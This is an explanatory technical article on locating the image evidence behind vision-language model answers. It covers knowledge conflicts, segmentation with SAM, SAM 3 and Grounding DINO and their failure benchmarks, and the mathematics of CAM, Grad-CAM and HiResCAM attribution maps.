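# Locating the image evidence behind vision-language model answers with object segmentation and Grad-CAM

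## What it means for an answer to rest on part of an image

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model that takes images and text as input and generates text, such as a caption or an answer to a question about an image. A correct answer may come from the image, from what the model stored in its weights during training, or from both. To find which part of an image an answer rests on, researchers mostly use two kinds of tool. Object detectors and segmentation models, such as the Segment Anything Model (SAM), mark where an object is. Attribution methods, such as Grad-CAM, give each image location a score meant to reflect how much it contributed to the output. Interpreting either kind of result requires a definition of "rests on", which depends in part on how these models process an image.

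### From patches to the next word

Most vision-language models have three parts: a visual encoder, a projector and a language model. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling Cross-Modality Knowledge Conflicts in Large Vision-Language Models*, write the whole design as one expression:

$$p_{\text{LM}}\big(y \mid F(V(x_{\text{image}})),\ \text{embed}(x_{\text{text}})\big)$$

The encoder V cuts the image into small square patches and turns each into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The projector F converts these vectors into image tokens, which have the same format that the language model uses for words. Each token stands for one patch. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) describes a simple case, the model LLaVA-1.5, which resizes every image to 336 by 336 pixels and produces a 24 by 24 grid of tokens, 576 in all.

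Among newer models, InternVL-3.5 merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring features into one token. It also processes a large image both as separate tiles and as one small thumbnail, so a single object can occupy tokens in both views. Qwen3-VL merges features in the same way, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), and *Rethinking Sequence Compression with Test-time Regression* (2026) describes the design as widely adopted. Merging limits the resolution of any map drawn on the tokens. Patches also exchange information inside the encoder before the language model receives anything, as Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seeing without Looking*. A token at the position of a strawberry may therefore carry information about the bowl beside it, and deleting that token may not remove all the model's information about the strawberry.

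The language model receives the image tokens together with the tokens of the question, which are words or pieces of words. Its layers mix them through attention, an operation in which each token takes in a weighted blend of information from the tokens before it. In LLaVA-1.5 the question and answer tokens gather information from the image tokens and not the other way round, as *What's in the Image?* (2024) explains. At the last position the model gives every possible next token a raw score, the logit, and converts the logits z into probabilities:

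$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{w'} e^{z_{w'}}}$$

The model then picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. For models of this type, *LRCP* (2026) gives the probability of a whole answer as the product of its token probabilities, each conditioned on the image, the question and the tokens already generated. So a word late in a long answer can rest on the image, the question, stored knowledge or the model's own earlier words.

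### One question with two possible sources

Suppose a model is shown a picture of a ripe strawberry, is asked "What colour is the strawberry?" and answers "red". The image tokens could have raised the logit for "red", since the berry in the picture is red. The word "strawberry" in the question could have raised it just as well, because the training data contain many red strawberries. Knowledge stored in a model's weights in this way is called parametric knowledge, and it reflects what is typical. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) reports probing a model for the colour of a strawberry 30 times without an image and never getting "blue" or "white", although white strawberries exist.

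A model's answer shows whether it relied on the image or on parametric knowledge only when the two support different answers, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. For example, if a photograph of a strawberry is recoloured blue, the image supports "blue" and parametric knowledge supports "red".

Conflicts also occur without any editing. Zhu and colleagues asked models the same question about a landmark or other named entity twice, once with its photograph and once with its name in text. On questions from the ViQuAE dataset, LLaVA-34B's two answers differed in 24.9 percent of the cases where it could name the entity from its photograph. The model was also 4.4 percentage points less accurate with photographs. Zhu and colleagues subtract that gap and treat the remaining 20.5 percent as a minimum rate of conflict between the knowledge stored in the model's visual and language parts. The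 true rate could be lower, because guesses that are wrong in one format and right in the other cancel out in the accuracy figures but still count as disagreements.

### Location, processing and dependence

People often confuse three claims about a region of an image: that the object is there, that the model processed the region, and that the answer depends on it. Suppose a vision-language model is asked the color of a strawberry in the lower left corner of a photograph and answers "red." A detector or SAM can establish that the strawberry is there without running the vision-language model. The model processed the region if patches from that corner became tokens and later tokens used information from them. The answer depends on the region if the probability of "red" would have been different had the corner held something else.

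A model's answer can depend only slightly on an object that is clearly visible. Lan and colleagues took questions about whether an object was present, found the object with a detector and SAM 2, and blacked out exactly its pixels. On the POPE benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B answered "yes" for 99 percent of the intact pictures and 94 percent of the masked ones. The drop may be small partly because the black silhouette keeps the object's outline. Blacking out the whole bounding box lowered the rate to 84 percent. Across the models they examined, the margin between "yes" and "no" shrank even where the answer stayed the same, so an answer can depend partly on an object without changing when the object is masked.

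In other cases, the answer depends on the part of the image that shows the object. Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced the tokens covering an object, about 8 percent of the total in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, with an average token that carried no information about the image. The share of objects the model named correctly fell from 58.1 to 19.4 percent. Replacing the same number of random tokens lowered it by 1.5 points. They had kept only images in which the models stopped recognising the object once software had painted it out, so these cases were already selected for dependence on the object. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports the same pattern, also after excluding objects that a model would name from context alone.

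S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, reported a more pessimistic result. They corrupted an image, restored the clean internal state of one token at a time, and measured how much of the model's original score returned. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the correlation between a token's effect and its patch's overlap with the target object's box was 0.062 over 100 samples. In six larger models it ranged from about −0.02 to 0.09. They measured overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. This is low for small patches even when they lie inside the box; a patch wholly inside a box twenty times its size scores only 0.05. One influential token they describe as outside the target has an IoU of 0.049, so it overlaps the box at least partly. The stronger evidence is that several of the most influential tokens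 had no overlap with the target.

A model can also process part of an image without its answer depending on that part. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured attention on images in which people had marked the evidence for the answer. Attention in the deeper layers concentrated on the marked regions even when the model answered wrongly. In an example from *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), the final layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B attends to the legs of a three-legged animal, but the model still gives the wrong count.

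DeepStack models, which feed image features into the language model at its input and again at deeper layers, provide a cleaner demonstration. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) gave the input and the deeper layers different versions of the same photograph. When only the deeper layers received an object recoloured from red to blue, the original DeepStack model changed 63 percent of its answers about that object. Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B changed none, even though they had received the blue features. But on synthetic images, when Du and colleagues washed out the colour at the input, the conflicting features at the deeper layers had more influence on the scores. How much an answer depends on one piece of visual evidence therefore varies with what other information the model has.

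### Necessary and sufficient regions

Dependence has two common definitions. A region is necessary if removing it changes the answer, and sufficient if the model gives the same answer when shown only that region. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, looked for the smallest region of each type in a photograph of seals. A fragment of one face with whiskers was enough for the classifier to output "seal" with over 90 percent confidence. To prevent that output, they had to remove a much larger area, because every seal in the picture was evidence.

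If an image shows two strawberries in a bowl, either one is sufficient for the answer "red", but neither is necessary, because the other remains if one is removed. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) makes the same point with two dogs. An answer that stays the same after one object is removed therefore does not show that the model ignored the image.

Parametric knowledge can also make sufficiency tests misleading. If a model would answer "red" to a blank picture, then every region of the photograph passes the test, including an empty corner of the tablecloth, and no region is necessary. A sufficiency result therefore means little unless the model is also tested without the image. It also helps to look at the probabilities as well as the final answer. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (2026) defines visual evidence as the regions whose alteration changes the model's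 distribution over answers. Under this definition, a berry that raises the probability of "red" from 70 to 95 percent counts as evidence even though the answer stays the same.

### Faithful and plausible maps

An attribution map assigns a score to each image location. The map is faithful if it marks what the output depends on, and plausible if it marks what a person would expect to matter. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched a model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They likewise object to human-made labels, because these encode what the model should have used.

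The objection applies to the common practice of scoring a map by its overlap with an object mask. A map that covers the strawberry neatly will have a high IoU with the strawberry's mask, but if the model took "red" from the wording of the question, the map is plausible and unfaithful. A map can also be faithful but implausible. Dabkowski and Gal describe a classifier whose training set contains snow only in pictures of polar bears, so it could label every bear correctly by detecting the snow. A faithful map for that classifier would mark the snow, which would look wrong to most people.

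Giving each location a single score also assumes that locations contribute independently, which Jacovi and Goldberg identify as an assumption behind heat maps in general. The two strawberries violate this assumption, because removing either one leaves the answer unchanged but removing both may change it. Partly for such reasons, Jacovi and Goldberg recommend asking how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. There is no settled measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers use proxies with different assumptions, and that conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

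### What accuracy leaves open

High accuracy on questions about ordinary photographs doesn't show whether a model is using the image, because the image and the model's parametric knowledge usually agree. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, asked five models what colour an object in a picture was and what colour such objects usually are. With true colours, accuracy was between 86 and 96 percent on both questions. With recoloured objects, accuracy on the "usually" question fell to between 17.7 and 55.7 percent, because the models tended to name the colour in the picture. This reliance on the image could not be seen from the scores on ordinary pictures.

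Benchmarks can hide reliance on memory in the same way. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five models the questions from 18 vision-language benchmarks without the images. They discarded yes/no questions that the models got right more than 80 percent of the time, and other questions that the models got right more than 50 percent of the time. This removed 40.7 percent of the 23,250 items.

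In *Quantifying Memorization and Retriever Performance in Retrieval-Augmented Vision-Language Models*, Carragher, Jha and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much models rely on memory. They used WebQA, a benchmark in which a system retrieves the sources relevant to a question, here one or two captioned images, and then answers from them. WebQA labels the right sources, which makes it possible to find cases where retrieval failed but the answer was correct. If the retrieved sources did not contain the answer, the model presumably had it in its weights.

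Their Unsupported Correctness Rate is the probability of a correct answer given that retrieval failed. When GPT-4o chose its own sources, retrieval failed on 401 questions and the model answered 104 of them correctly, a rate of 0.26. With the right sources its accuracy was 59 percent. The Parametric Proxy Rate compares the worst retriever with the best:

$$\text{PPR} = \frac{\text{accuracy with random wrong sources}}{\text{accuracy with the right sources}}$$

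A rate near 1 means that the sources hardly matter. GPT-4o had a rate of 0.32, compared with 0.82 for MH-VoLTA, a smaller model that Carragher and colleagues had finetuned on WebQA. Finetuning raised the rate of another model, Qwen2, from 0.53 to 0.77. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are now of historical interest, but researchers still use a similar measure. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) divided accuracy without images by accuracy with them for four newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy without the images.

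Ratios like these reflect guessing and refusals to answer as well as memory. More than half of the WebQA questions in Carragher and colleagues' breakdown by category are yes/no questions, where a guess is often right. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern about answers that survive the removal of an image. A model that declines to answer from irrelevant sources will also get a low rate, however much it has memorised.

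Carragher and colleagues found a more specific problem in their own data. The Unsupported Correctness Rate rose when they used better retrievers, from 0.26 to 0.44 for Qwen2, although a better retriever should not increase what a model has memorized. They traced the rise to WebQA's labels, because sources marked as wrong often contain enough evidence to answer the question. Some of the answers they had attributed to memory therefore came from reading a mislabelled source.

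Both rates describe a whole set of questions, so neither can be used to tell where a single answer came from. Carragher and colleagues suggested that later work measure reliance more directly, with Grad-CAM or with object detection, for which they cite SAM 2. They also proposed creating knowledge conflicts deliberately, as in text experiments that replace one name in a source with another so that the source no longer supports the answer the model has memorised.

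## Finding and outlining objects with detectors and SAM

Carragher and colleagues proposed object detection as a more direct way to measure reliance on the image. A detector returns a rectangular box around each object it finds, with a label and a confidence score. A segmentation model returns a mask, the set of pixels it assigns to one object or region. Masks are more precise than boxes for thin or curved objects. If a pencil lies diagonally on a table, for example, most of the box around it contains table.

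Researchers compare two boxes or two masks by their intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose a strawberry fills a box of 10 by 10 pixels, and a detector draws a box of the same size 2 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 pixels and together cover 100 + 100 − 80 = 120, so the IoU is 0.67. An error of 5 pixels lowers it to 50/150, or 0.33. A box of 20 by 20 pixels that contains the whole strawberry has an IoU of only 100/400, or 0.25, because extra area lowers the IoU, as missing area does. In many benchmarks, a detection counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5.

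### Detecting whatever the text names

Older detectors could find only the categories on a fixed list. An open-vocabulary detector takes the object's name as text, so it can look for objects that aren't on a preset list. *Grounding DINO* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used open-vocabulary detector, made by adding language to an existing detector at several stages.

Grounding DINO first turns the image and the text into two sets of vectors, typically more than 10,000 for the image and fewer than 256 for the text. Attention then runs in both directions between the sets, so that the vectors for a patch of strawberry take in information from the word "strawberry" and the reverse. Next, the detector keeps the 900 image positions that best match any word in the text. If x is an image vector and t a text vector, it ranks position i by

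$$\max_j \; x_i \cdot t_j$$

A six-layer decoder refines these 900 candidates into boxes and scores each one against each word to determine which phrase goes with the box. When a prompt lists several categories, the detector blocks attention between unrelated names, so adding "table" to the prompt does not change how it represents "cat".

For a phrase that refers to one object, such as "the dog on the left", Liu and colleagues take the box with the highest score. This rule returns a box even for a picture with no dog, because some box always has the highest score. A minimum confidence score can prevent this, but only if the detector gives every box a low score when the object is absent.

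### How SAM turns a prompt into a mask

SAM starts from a location instead of a name. A user clicks on a point, draws a box or supplies a rough mask, and the model outlines the object there. The design that Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023), in *Segment Anything*, describe has three parts:

1. An image encoder, which does most of the computation, converts the picture into a grid of vectors. It runs once per picture.
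2. A prompt encoder converts each point or box into vectors that represent its position and its type.
3. A mask decoder lets the prompt vectors and the image vectors exchange information through attention, enlarges the grid, and computes for each location the probability that it belongs to the object.

The prompt encoder and mask decoder together take about 50 milliseconds in a web browser, so a user can try many prompts on one picture.

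A single click is often ambiguous, because a point on a shirt could mean the shirt or the person wearing it. A model with only one output would average the possible masks and match neither. SAM therefore produces three masks, which often correspond to a whole object, a part and a smaller part, and estimates each mask's IoU with the true mask. During training, Mintun and colleagues corrected only the best of the three, so the others could represent different interpretations of the click. Software that keeps the mask with the highest estimate may still return the person when the user meant the shirt, because the estimate measures only the quality of the outline.

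SAM outlines objects but does not name them. Its training set contains 1.1 billion masks on 11 million images. In the early stages, annotators outlined objects by hand. Mintun and colleagues asked them to pick things they could name but did not collect the names. SAM 2, released in 2024, extended the model to video by adding a memory of earlier frames. Like SAM, it needs a point, box or mask as a prompt.

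### Segmenting by name with SAM 3

*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) added text prompts. The model takes a short noun phrase, such as "striped cat", and returns a separate mask for every matching object. A user can also draw a box around one example and ask for all similar objects.

Inside SAM 3, many candidate detections compete to match the phrase, while a separate component, the presence token, estimates whether the phrase applies to anything in the picture at all. The final score of candidate i is the product of two probabilities:

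$$s_i = p(\text{concept present}) \times p(\text{candidate } i \text{ matches} \mid \text{concept present})$$

Carion and colleagues separated recognising an object from outlining it because recognition benefits from context across the whole image, whereas outlining is a local task. SAM 3 multiplies each candidate's match probability by the picture's presence score, which can cause it to miss objects. A candidate with a match probability of 0.95 in a picture with a presence score of 0.4 gets a final score of 0.38, below the usual cutoff of 0.5, so SAM 3 returns nothing. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) reports failures of this kind for concepts such as "transparent object". One part of the network responded to many such concepts, but a low presence score could block every detection.

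Carion and colleagues evaluated SAM 3 by multiplying two scores. The mask score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the model outlines a concept in pictures that contain it. The presence score measures how well the model decides whether a picture contains the concept. It is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect decisions, about 0 for chance and negative for decisions worse than chance. On their main benchmark, SAM 3 had a combined score of 54.1, compared with 24.6 for the best earlier system, 3.3 for a small version of Grounding DINO and 72.8 for people. The human score is well below 100 partly because phrases can be ambiguous, so annotators can disagree about, for example, whether a mirror includes its frame.

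The newest release, SAM 3.1, came out on 27 March 2026. According to Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026), it tracks up to 16 objects in one pass, which doubles the speed on videos with a moderate number of objects. The update is for video and does not change the kind of prompt the model accepts.

### From a question to a mask

To find the object behind "What colour is the strawberry?", a researcher first extracts the noun "strawberry", by hand or with a language model. Grounding DINO returns a box for the noun, and SAM uses the box as a prompt to produce a mask. This combination is called Grounded SAM. SAM 3 can replace both models because it produces a mask directly from the noun.

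To compare the mask with a vision-language model's image tokens, the researcher has to convert it from pixels to patches. In LLaVA-1.5, each token stands for a patch of 14 by 14 pixels in the resized picture. A patch at the edge of the strawberry contains both berry and bowl, so the researcher has to choose how much berry a patch must contain to count as part of the strawberry.

Choosing the noun is harder when the question does not name the evidence. For "What is the woman holding?", the noun has to come from the answer. If the vision-language model wrongly answered "an umbrella", the researcher would prompt the segmenter for an object that is not in the picture. SAM 3's output also depends critically on how the prompt represents the target, according to *From Visual Matching to Textual Conditioning* (2026). Because SAM 3 processes each phrase separately and never compares the concepts,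 the masks for "person" and "rider" can overlap in any way (*Queries Knew More Than We Thought*, 2026).

Long descriptions cause more trouble. Meta gives "the second to last book from the right on the top shelf" as a phrase that SAM 3 does not support. One solution is to let a vision-language model operate the segmenter. In SAM 3 Agent, the vision-language model proposes a short phrase, checks the masks that SAM 3 returns, and tries other phrases until the result is satisfactory. The user can then start from a question like "What object in the picture is used for controlling and guiding a horse?", for which "reins" would be a suitable phrase. In a comparison on referring phrases in *LLMSeg* (2026), SAM 3 scored 38.7 when it received the phrase directly and 75.3 when Gemini-3.7-Flash operated it.

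### What a mask leaves out

This chain uses at most a noun from the answer of the model under study, so a mask shows where the strawberry is but not what the model used to answer. SAM 3 Agent has the same limit, even if the vision-language model that operates the segmenter also gave the answer, because choosing a phrase for SAM 3 is a new task and the model may use different information for it.

The evidence for some answers is a relation between objects or a property of the whole scene, rather than an object. For the question "Is the cup to the left of the laptop?", a segmenter can outline the cup and the laptop, but the evidence is their relative position. The same two masks would serve equally well for asking which object is larger. The evidence that a photograph shows early evening may be the colour of the sky, the length of the shadows and a general dimness, but "evening" has no outline.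 Carion and colleagues acknowledge that some phrases, such as "brand identity", have no region to outline.

When a model correctly says that an object is absent, such as by answering "no" to "Is there a dog in the room?", the correct mask for "dog" is empty. But the evidence is spread across the picture, because a dog anywhere in it would have made the answer wrong. An empty mask is also ambiguous, since SAM 3 returns one both when there is no dog and when it has missed the dog.

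When an image contains several instances of an object, segmentation does not show which of them the model used for its answer. For a bowl with two strawberries, SAM 3 returns two masks, but the answer "red" could rest on either berry or on both. A researcher who uses Grounding DINO and keeps only the box with the highest detection score gets one berry, which may not be the one the model relied on.

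Masks are most misleading when a model infers its answer from context, because they can still look right. Suppose a model answers "tennis" when asked which sport a woman is playing. The obvious noun to give SAM 3 is "racket", and SAM 3 will outline the racket neatly, but the model may have recognised the court instead. The researcher chose the racket as the evidence before running any tool, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human-made labels also applies to the mask.

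### When appearance and concept disagree

Segmenters use context too, as the design of SAM 3's presence token assumes, and their errors can affect even the claim that the named object is there. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Concepts*, tested how often misleading cues cause such errors. Their benchmark, CAFE, contains 2,146 edited photographs. Each edit leaves the outline of one object in place, so the original mask remains valid, and changes something else:

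- **Surface** (1,111 images): a suitcase gets a giraffe's pattern. The correct name is "suitcase" and the misleading one is "giraffe".
- **Surroundings** (593 images): a teddy bear sits in a snowy landscape, and the misleading name is "polar bear".
- **Material** (442 images): an aeroplane turns into a cloud of the same shape. The correct name is now "cloud", and the misleading one is "real airplane".

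Gemini 3 wrote the editing instructions, and an image model carried them out. Human reviewers then rejected more than 95 percent of the 48,423 edited images, keeping an image only if at least two of three experts agreed the edit was valid.

Liang and colleagues gave each segmenter the correct name and the misleading name in separate runs. The table shows the percentage of misleading names for which the segmenter returned a mask confident enough to count as a detection. The confidence cutoff was 0.5 for SAM 3, and they tuned it on a different dataset for the other models without an agent.

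| System | Surface | Surroundings | Material | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 10.3 | 7.9 | 66.3 | 21.2 |
| OpenSeeD | 1.1 | 4.7 | 63.3 | 14.9 |
| OWLv2 with SAM | 7.0 | 25.5 | 62.7 | 23.6 |
| YOLO-World | 18.7 | 70.5 | 89.6 | 47.6 |
| Grounded SAM 2 | 90.5 | 98.1 | 99.3 | 94.5 |
| SAM 3 operated by GPT-5.5 | 8.1 | 12.0 | 29.2 | 13.5 |

SAM 3's mistaken masks were mostly accurate outlines of the edited object. The error rates hardly changed when Liang and colleagues raised the required overlap with the original mask from an IoU of 0.3 to 0.7. An accurate outline therefore doesn't show that the name is right. In 37.8 percent of the material edits, SAM 3 outlined the object under the misleading name and failed to find it under the correct one.

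Grounded SAM 2, which combines Grounding DINO with SAM 2.1, returned a mask for almost every misleading name. It located objects fairly well under their correct names, so it is useful when a researcher already knows that the object is in the picture, but its masks are poor evidence that the object is there. SAM 3 is probably better at judging whether an object is present, because Carion and colleagues trained it with many "hard negatives", phrases for things that might plausibly be in a picture but are not. In a shorter training run, raising their number from 0 to 30 per image improved the correlation between SAM 3's presence decisions and the truth from 0.44 to 0.68.

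The high error rates for material edits are harder to interpret. Liang and colleagues used names such as "real airplane", "living dove" and "functional bicycle", because people might reasonably call an aeroplane-shaped cloud an "airplane". A segmenter that gives little weight to the word "real" will fail these items even if it would also recognise the cloud. Some of the 66.3 percent may therefore reflect how SAM 3 handles adjectives. The surface and surroundings results avoid this problem, since people would not ordinarily call a suitcase with a giraffe's pattern a giraffe. On those edits, SAM 3 was wrong in about one case in ten or fewer. Letting GPT-5.5 operate SAM 3 more than halved the errors on material edits but slightly increased those on surroundings edits.

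### Asking for an object that is no longer there

In *Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning*, Li, Juvekar and colleagues (2025) replaced whole objects instead of changing their attributes. Their benchmark, HalluSegBench, has 3,673 pairs of pictures. In one pair, a yellow taxi replaces the blue bus from the original picture. The segmenter has to look for each vehicle in each picture. Of these four requests, only the two for a vehicle that is present should produce a mask.

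Standard overlap scores cannot grade the requests that should produce nothing. When the true mask is empty, every false mask gets an IoU of 0, whether it covers a few stray pixels or the entire taxi. Li and colleagues therefore defined a Confusion Mask Score. Let M be the true mask of the object that is actually there, C the part of the false mask that falls on this object, and N the part that falls elsewhere:

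$$\text{CMS} = \frac{\alpha |C| + |N|}{\alpha |M|}$$

With α set to 3, an error on the similar object counts three times as much as an error elsewhere. A segmenter that correctly returns no mask scores 0. If it is prompted for the bus but outlines exactly the taxi, it scores 1, and a false mask that extends beyond the taxi can score above 1.

Li and colleagues tested nine models, but not SAM 3. Most of the nine join a language model to a segmentation network. On short referring phrases, LISA-7B scored 0.31 when asked for the taxi in the original picture and 0.73 when asked for the bus in the edited one. Eight of the nine models scored higher on edited pictures, so Li and colleagues conclude that changing the picture misleads segmenters more than changing the words. The exception was VisionReasoner, which scored 0.82 on the originals and 0.69 on the edited pictures.

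A second measure gives less support to that conclusion. It is the IoU for a correct request minus the overlap that remains after either the words or the picture is changed, so a larger drop is better. LISA-7B fits the conclusion, with a drop of 0.45 when the words changed and 0.28 when the picture changed. For PixelLM-7B, Seg-Zero and VisionReasoner, however, the drop was larger when the picture changed. The two kinds of request also differ little, since each asks for an absent object while a similar one is in view. However, an image generator produced the edited pictures, so some of the gap could come from the editing.

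Training on such cases helps. Li and colleagues trained their model, RobustSeg, on all four requests, with an empty mask as the target where the object was missing. It had the lowest scores on referring phrases, at 0.11 for original pictures and 0.40 for edited ones. Small objects remain difficult. On edited pictures, LISA-7B scored 0.99 for small objects and 0.60 for large ones, according to the supplement to *Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning*.

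According to the supplement, Grounded SAM drew the true masks for the edited pictures, and people discarded masks that looked wrong. Here Grounded SAM had to outline a named object that was present, which it does well. But discarding its failures may have removed the pictures that are hardest to segment, so the benchmark may be somewhat easier than a random set of edits.

### Errors in masks that serve as a reference

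These mistakes matter most when researchers score an attribution map by its overlap with a mask, as in the WHOOPS-AHA! study of images that contradict common knowledge. An incomplete mask lowers the score of a good map. For example, an answer might depend on two strawberries of equal size. If the map marks both exactly but the segmenter finds only one, the IoU is 0.5.

An error that the segmenter shares with the vision-language model is harder to notice. Suppose the vision-language model mistakes the aeroplane-shaped cloud for a real aeroplane, the map highlights the cloud, and SAM 3 returns the cloud as its mask for "real airplane". The map and mask overlap almost perfectly, so the result looks like a correct answer based on a real aeroplane. Such shared errors are more likely in edited and unusual pictures, which contain cues that can mislead both models, and researchers need these pictures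 to study knowledge conflicts.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by getting the mask without relying on a model to recognise the object. If an edit leaves the object's outline unchanged, they can reuse the mask from the original photograph, as in CAFE. If the outline changes, a person can draw a box around the new object and use SAM to find its edges. This removes the risk of a wrong name, but the outline may still be poor. However the mask was made, its outline needs checking if it will also set the area for inpainting, because any part of the object outside the mask stays in the picture.

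## How Grad-CAM computes a map

Grad-CAM, unlike a segmenter, starts from a score that the model under study computed and traces it back to locations in the image. Researchers developed it for image classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list, and it is easiest to understand in that case.

These classifiers are convolutional neural networks. Each convolutional layer slides small filters across the image or the output of an earlier layer. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that shows how strongly one learned pattern, such as fur or a curved edge, is present at each location. The grid keeps the layout of the image, so its top left cell corresponds roughly to the top left of the image, but it is much coarser. In VGG-16, a classifier used in many of these studies, the feature maps of the last convolutional layer have only 14 by 14 cells.

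### Class activation mapping

Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping (CAM), an earlier method from *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015). CAM was designed for networks that apply global average pooling after the last convolutional layer, replacing each feature map with its average. A single layer of weights then turns these averages into one score per class.

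Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, let $Z$ be the number of cells in the grid, and let $w^c_k$ be the weight that connects feature map $k$ to class $c$. Leaving out a constant, the logit for class $c$ is

$$y^c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The second expression only changes the order of addition, but it splits the score into one term per location. The class activation map is the grid of these terms:

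$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The average of the map exactly equals the score, so the map accounts for the whole last step of the computation. The map also depends on the class. For one photograph of a building, the map for "dome" covers the round upper part and the map for "palace" covers the flat lower part.

Zhou and colleagues enlarged the maps to the size of the image and used them to find objects. They kept the locations with values above 20 percent of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. Their network had learned only from labels for whole images. On the ImageNet localisation test, their best version, which used some extra rules for choosing boxes, had an error rate of 37.1 percent with five guesses per image. AlexNet, an older network trained on hand-drawn boxes, had an error rate of 34.2 percent.

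CAM works only on networks with certain final layers. To apply it to other networks, Zhou and colleagues had to replace the final layers and retrain, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. The resulting map also applies to the rebuilt network, which may not use the same evidence as the original.

### Replacing the weights with gradients

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to rebuild the network. They replaced the weight $w^c_k$ with a quantity computed from gradients. The gradient $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ is the rate at which the score would change if the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$ increased very slightly and the rest of the layer stayed the same. Standard software computes all these gradients in one backward pass through the network. Grad-CAM then works as follows:

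1. Run the network on the image, choose a score $y^c$, and compute its gradient with respect to every value in one layer's feature maps. Researchers usually choose the last convolutional layer.
2. Average the gradients of each feature map over all locations to get one weight per feature map:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

3. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results, and set negative values to zero. The function that does this is called ReLU, with $\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(x, 0)$:

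$$L^c_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

4. Rescale the map to values between 0 and 1, enlarge it to the size of the image by interpolation, and lay it over the picture as a heat map.

Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because its patterns are complex enough to correspond to parts of objects and its grid still preserves their location. They discarded negative values because these probably belong to other classes in the image. Without that step, the maps sometimes covered more than the chosen object.

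For a network with global average pooling, the gradient of the class score with respect to each value in feature map $k$ is $w^c_k / Z$, and so is the average of these gradients. Grad-CAM therefore produces the positive part of the CAM map, up to a constant factor. For other networks, Grad-CAM is not equivalent to CAM, and the score need not equal the average of the map.

Rescaling always gives the brightest location the value 1, whether the evidence there was strong or barely present. A vivid heat map therefore does not show that the image mattered much to the score.

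### What averaging the gradients loses

A layer with two feature maps on a 2-by-2 grid is enough to show how Grad-CAM can go wrong. Let the values $A$ and their gradients $G$ be

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},\quad G^1 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix},\quad G^2 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

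The average gradients are $\alpha_1 = (-1+1+1+1)/4 = 0.5$ and $\alpha_2 = -1$. Grad-CAM therefore gives

$$\text{ReLU}\left(0.5\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\right) = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The map marks the top left as evidence for the class, but the gradient of the first feature map there is −1, so a stronger activation at that location lowers the score. The positive weight comes entirely from the other three locations, where the pattern is absent.

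HiResCAM, a variant from Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, skips the averaging. It multiplies each value by the gradient at the same location and then adds up the feature maps:

$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij} = \begin{pmatrix} -4 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

No value in this map is positive, so Grad-CAM has marked evidence against the class as evidence for it. If the score is a linear function of the feature maps, the gradients also hold for large changes, so setting the top left activation to zero would raise the score by 4.

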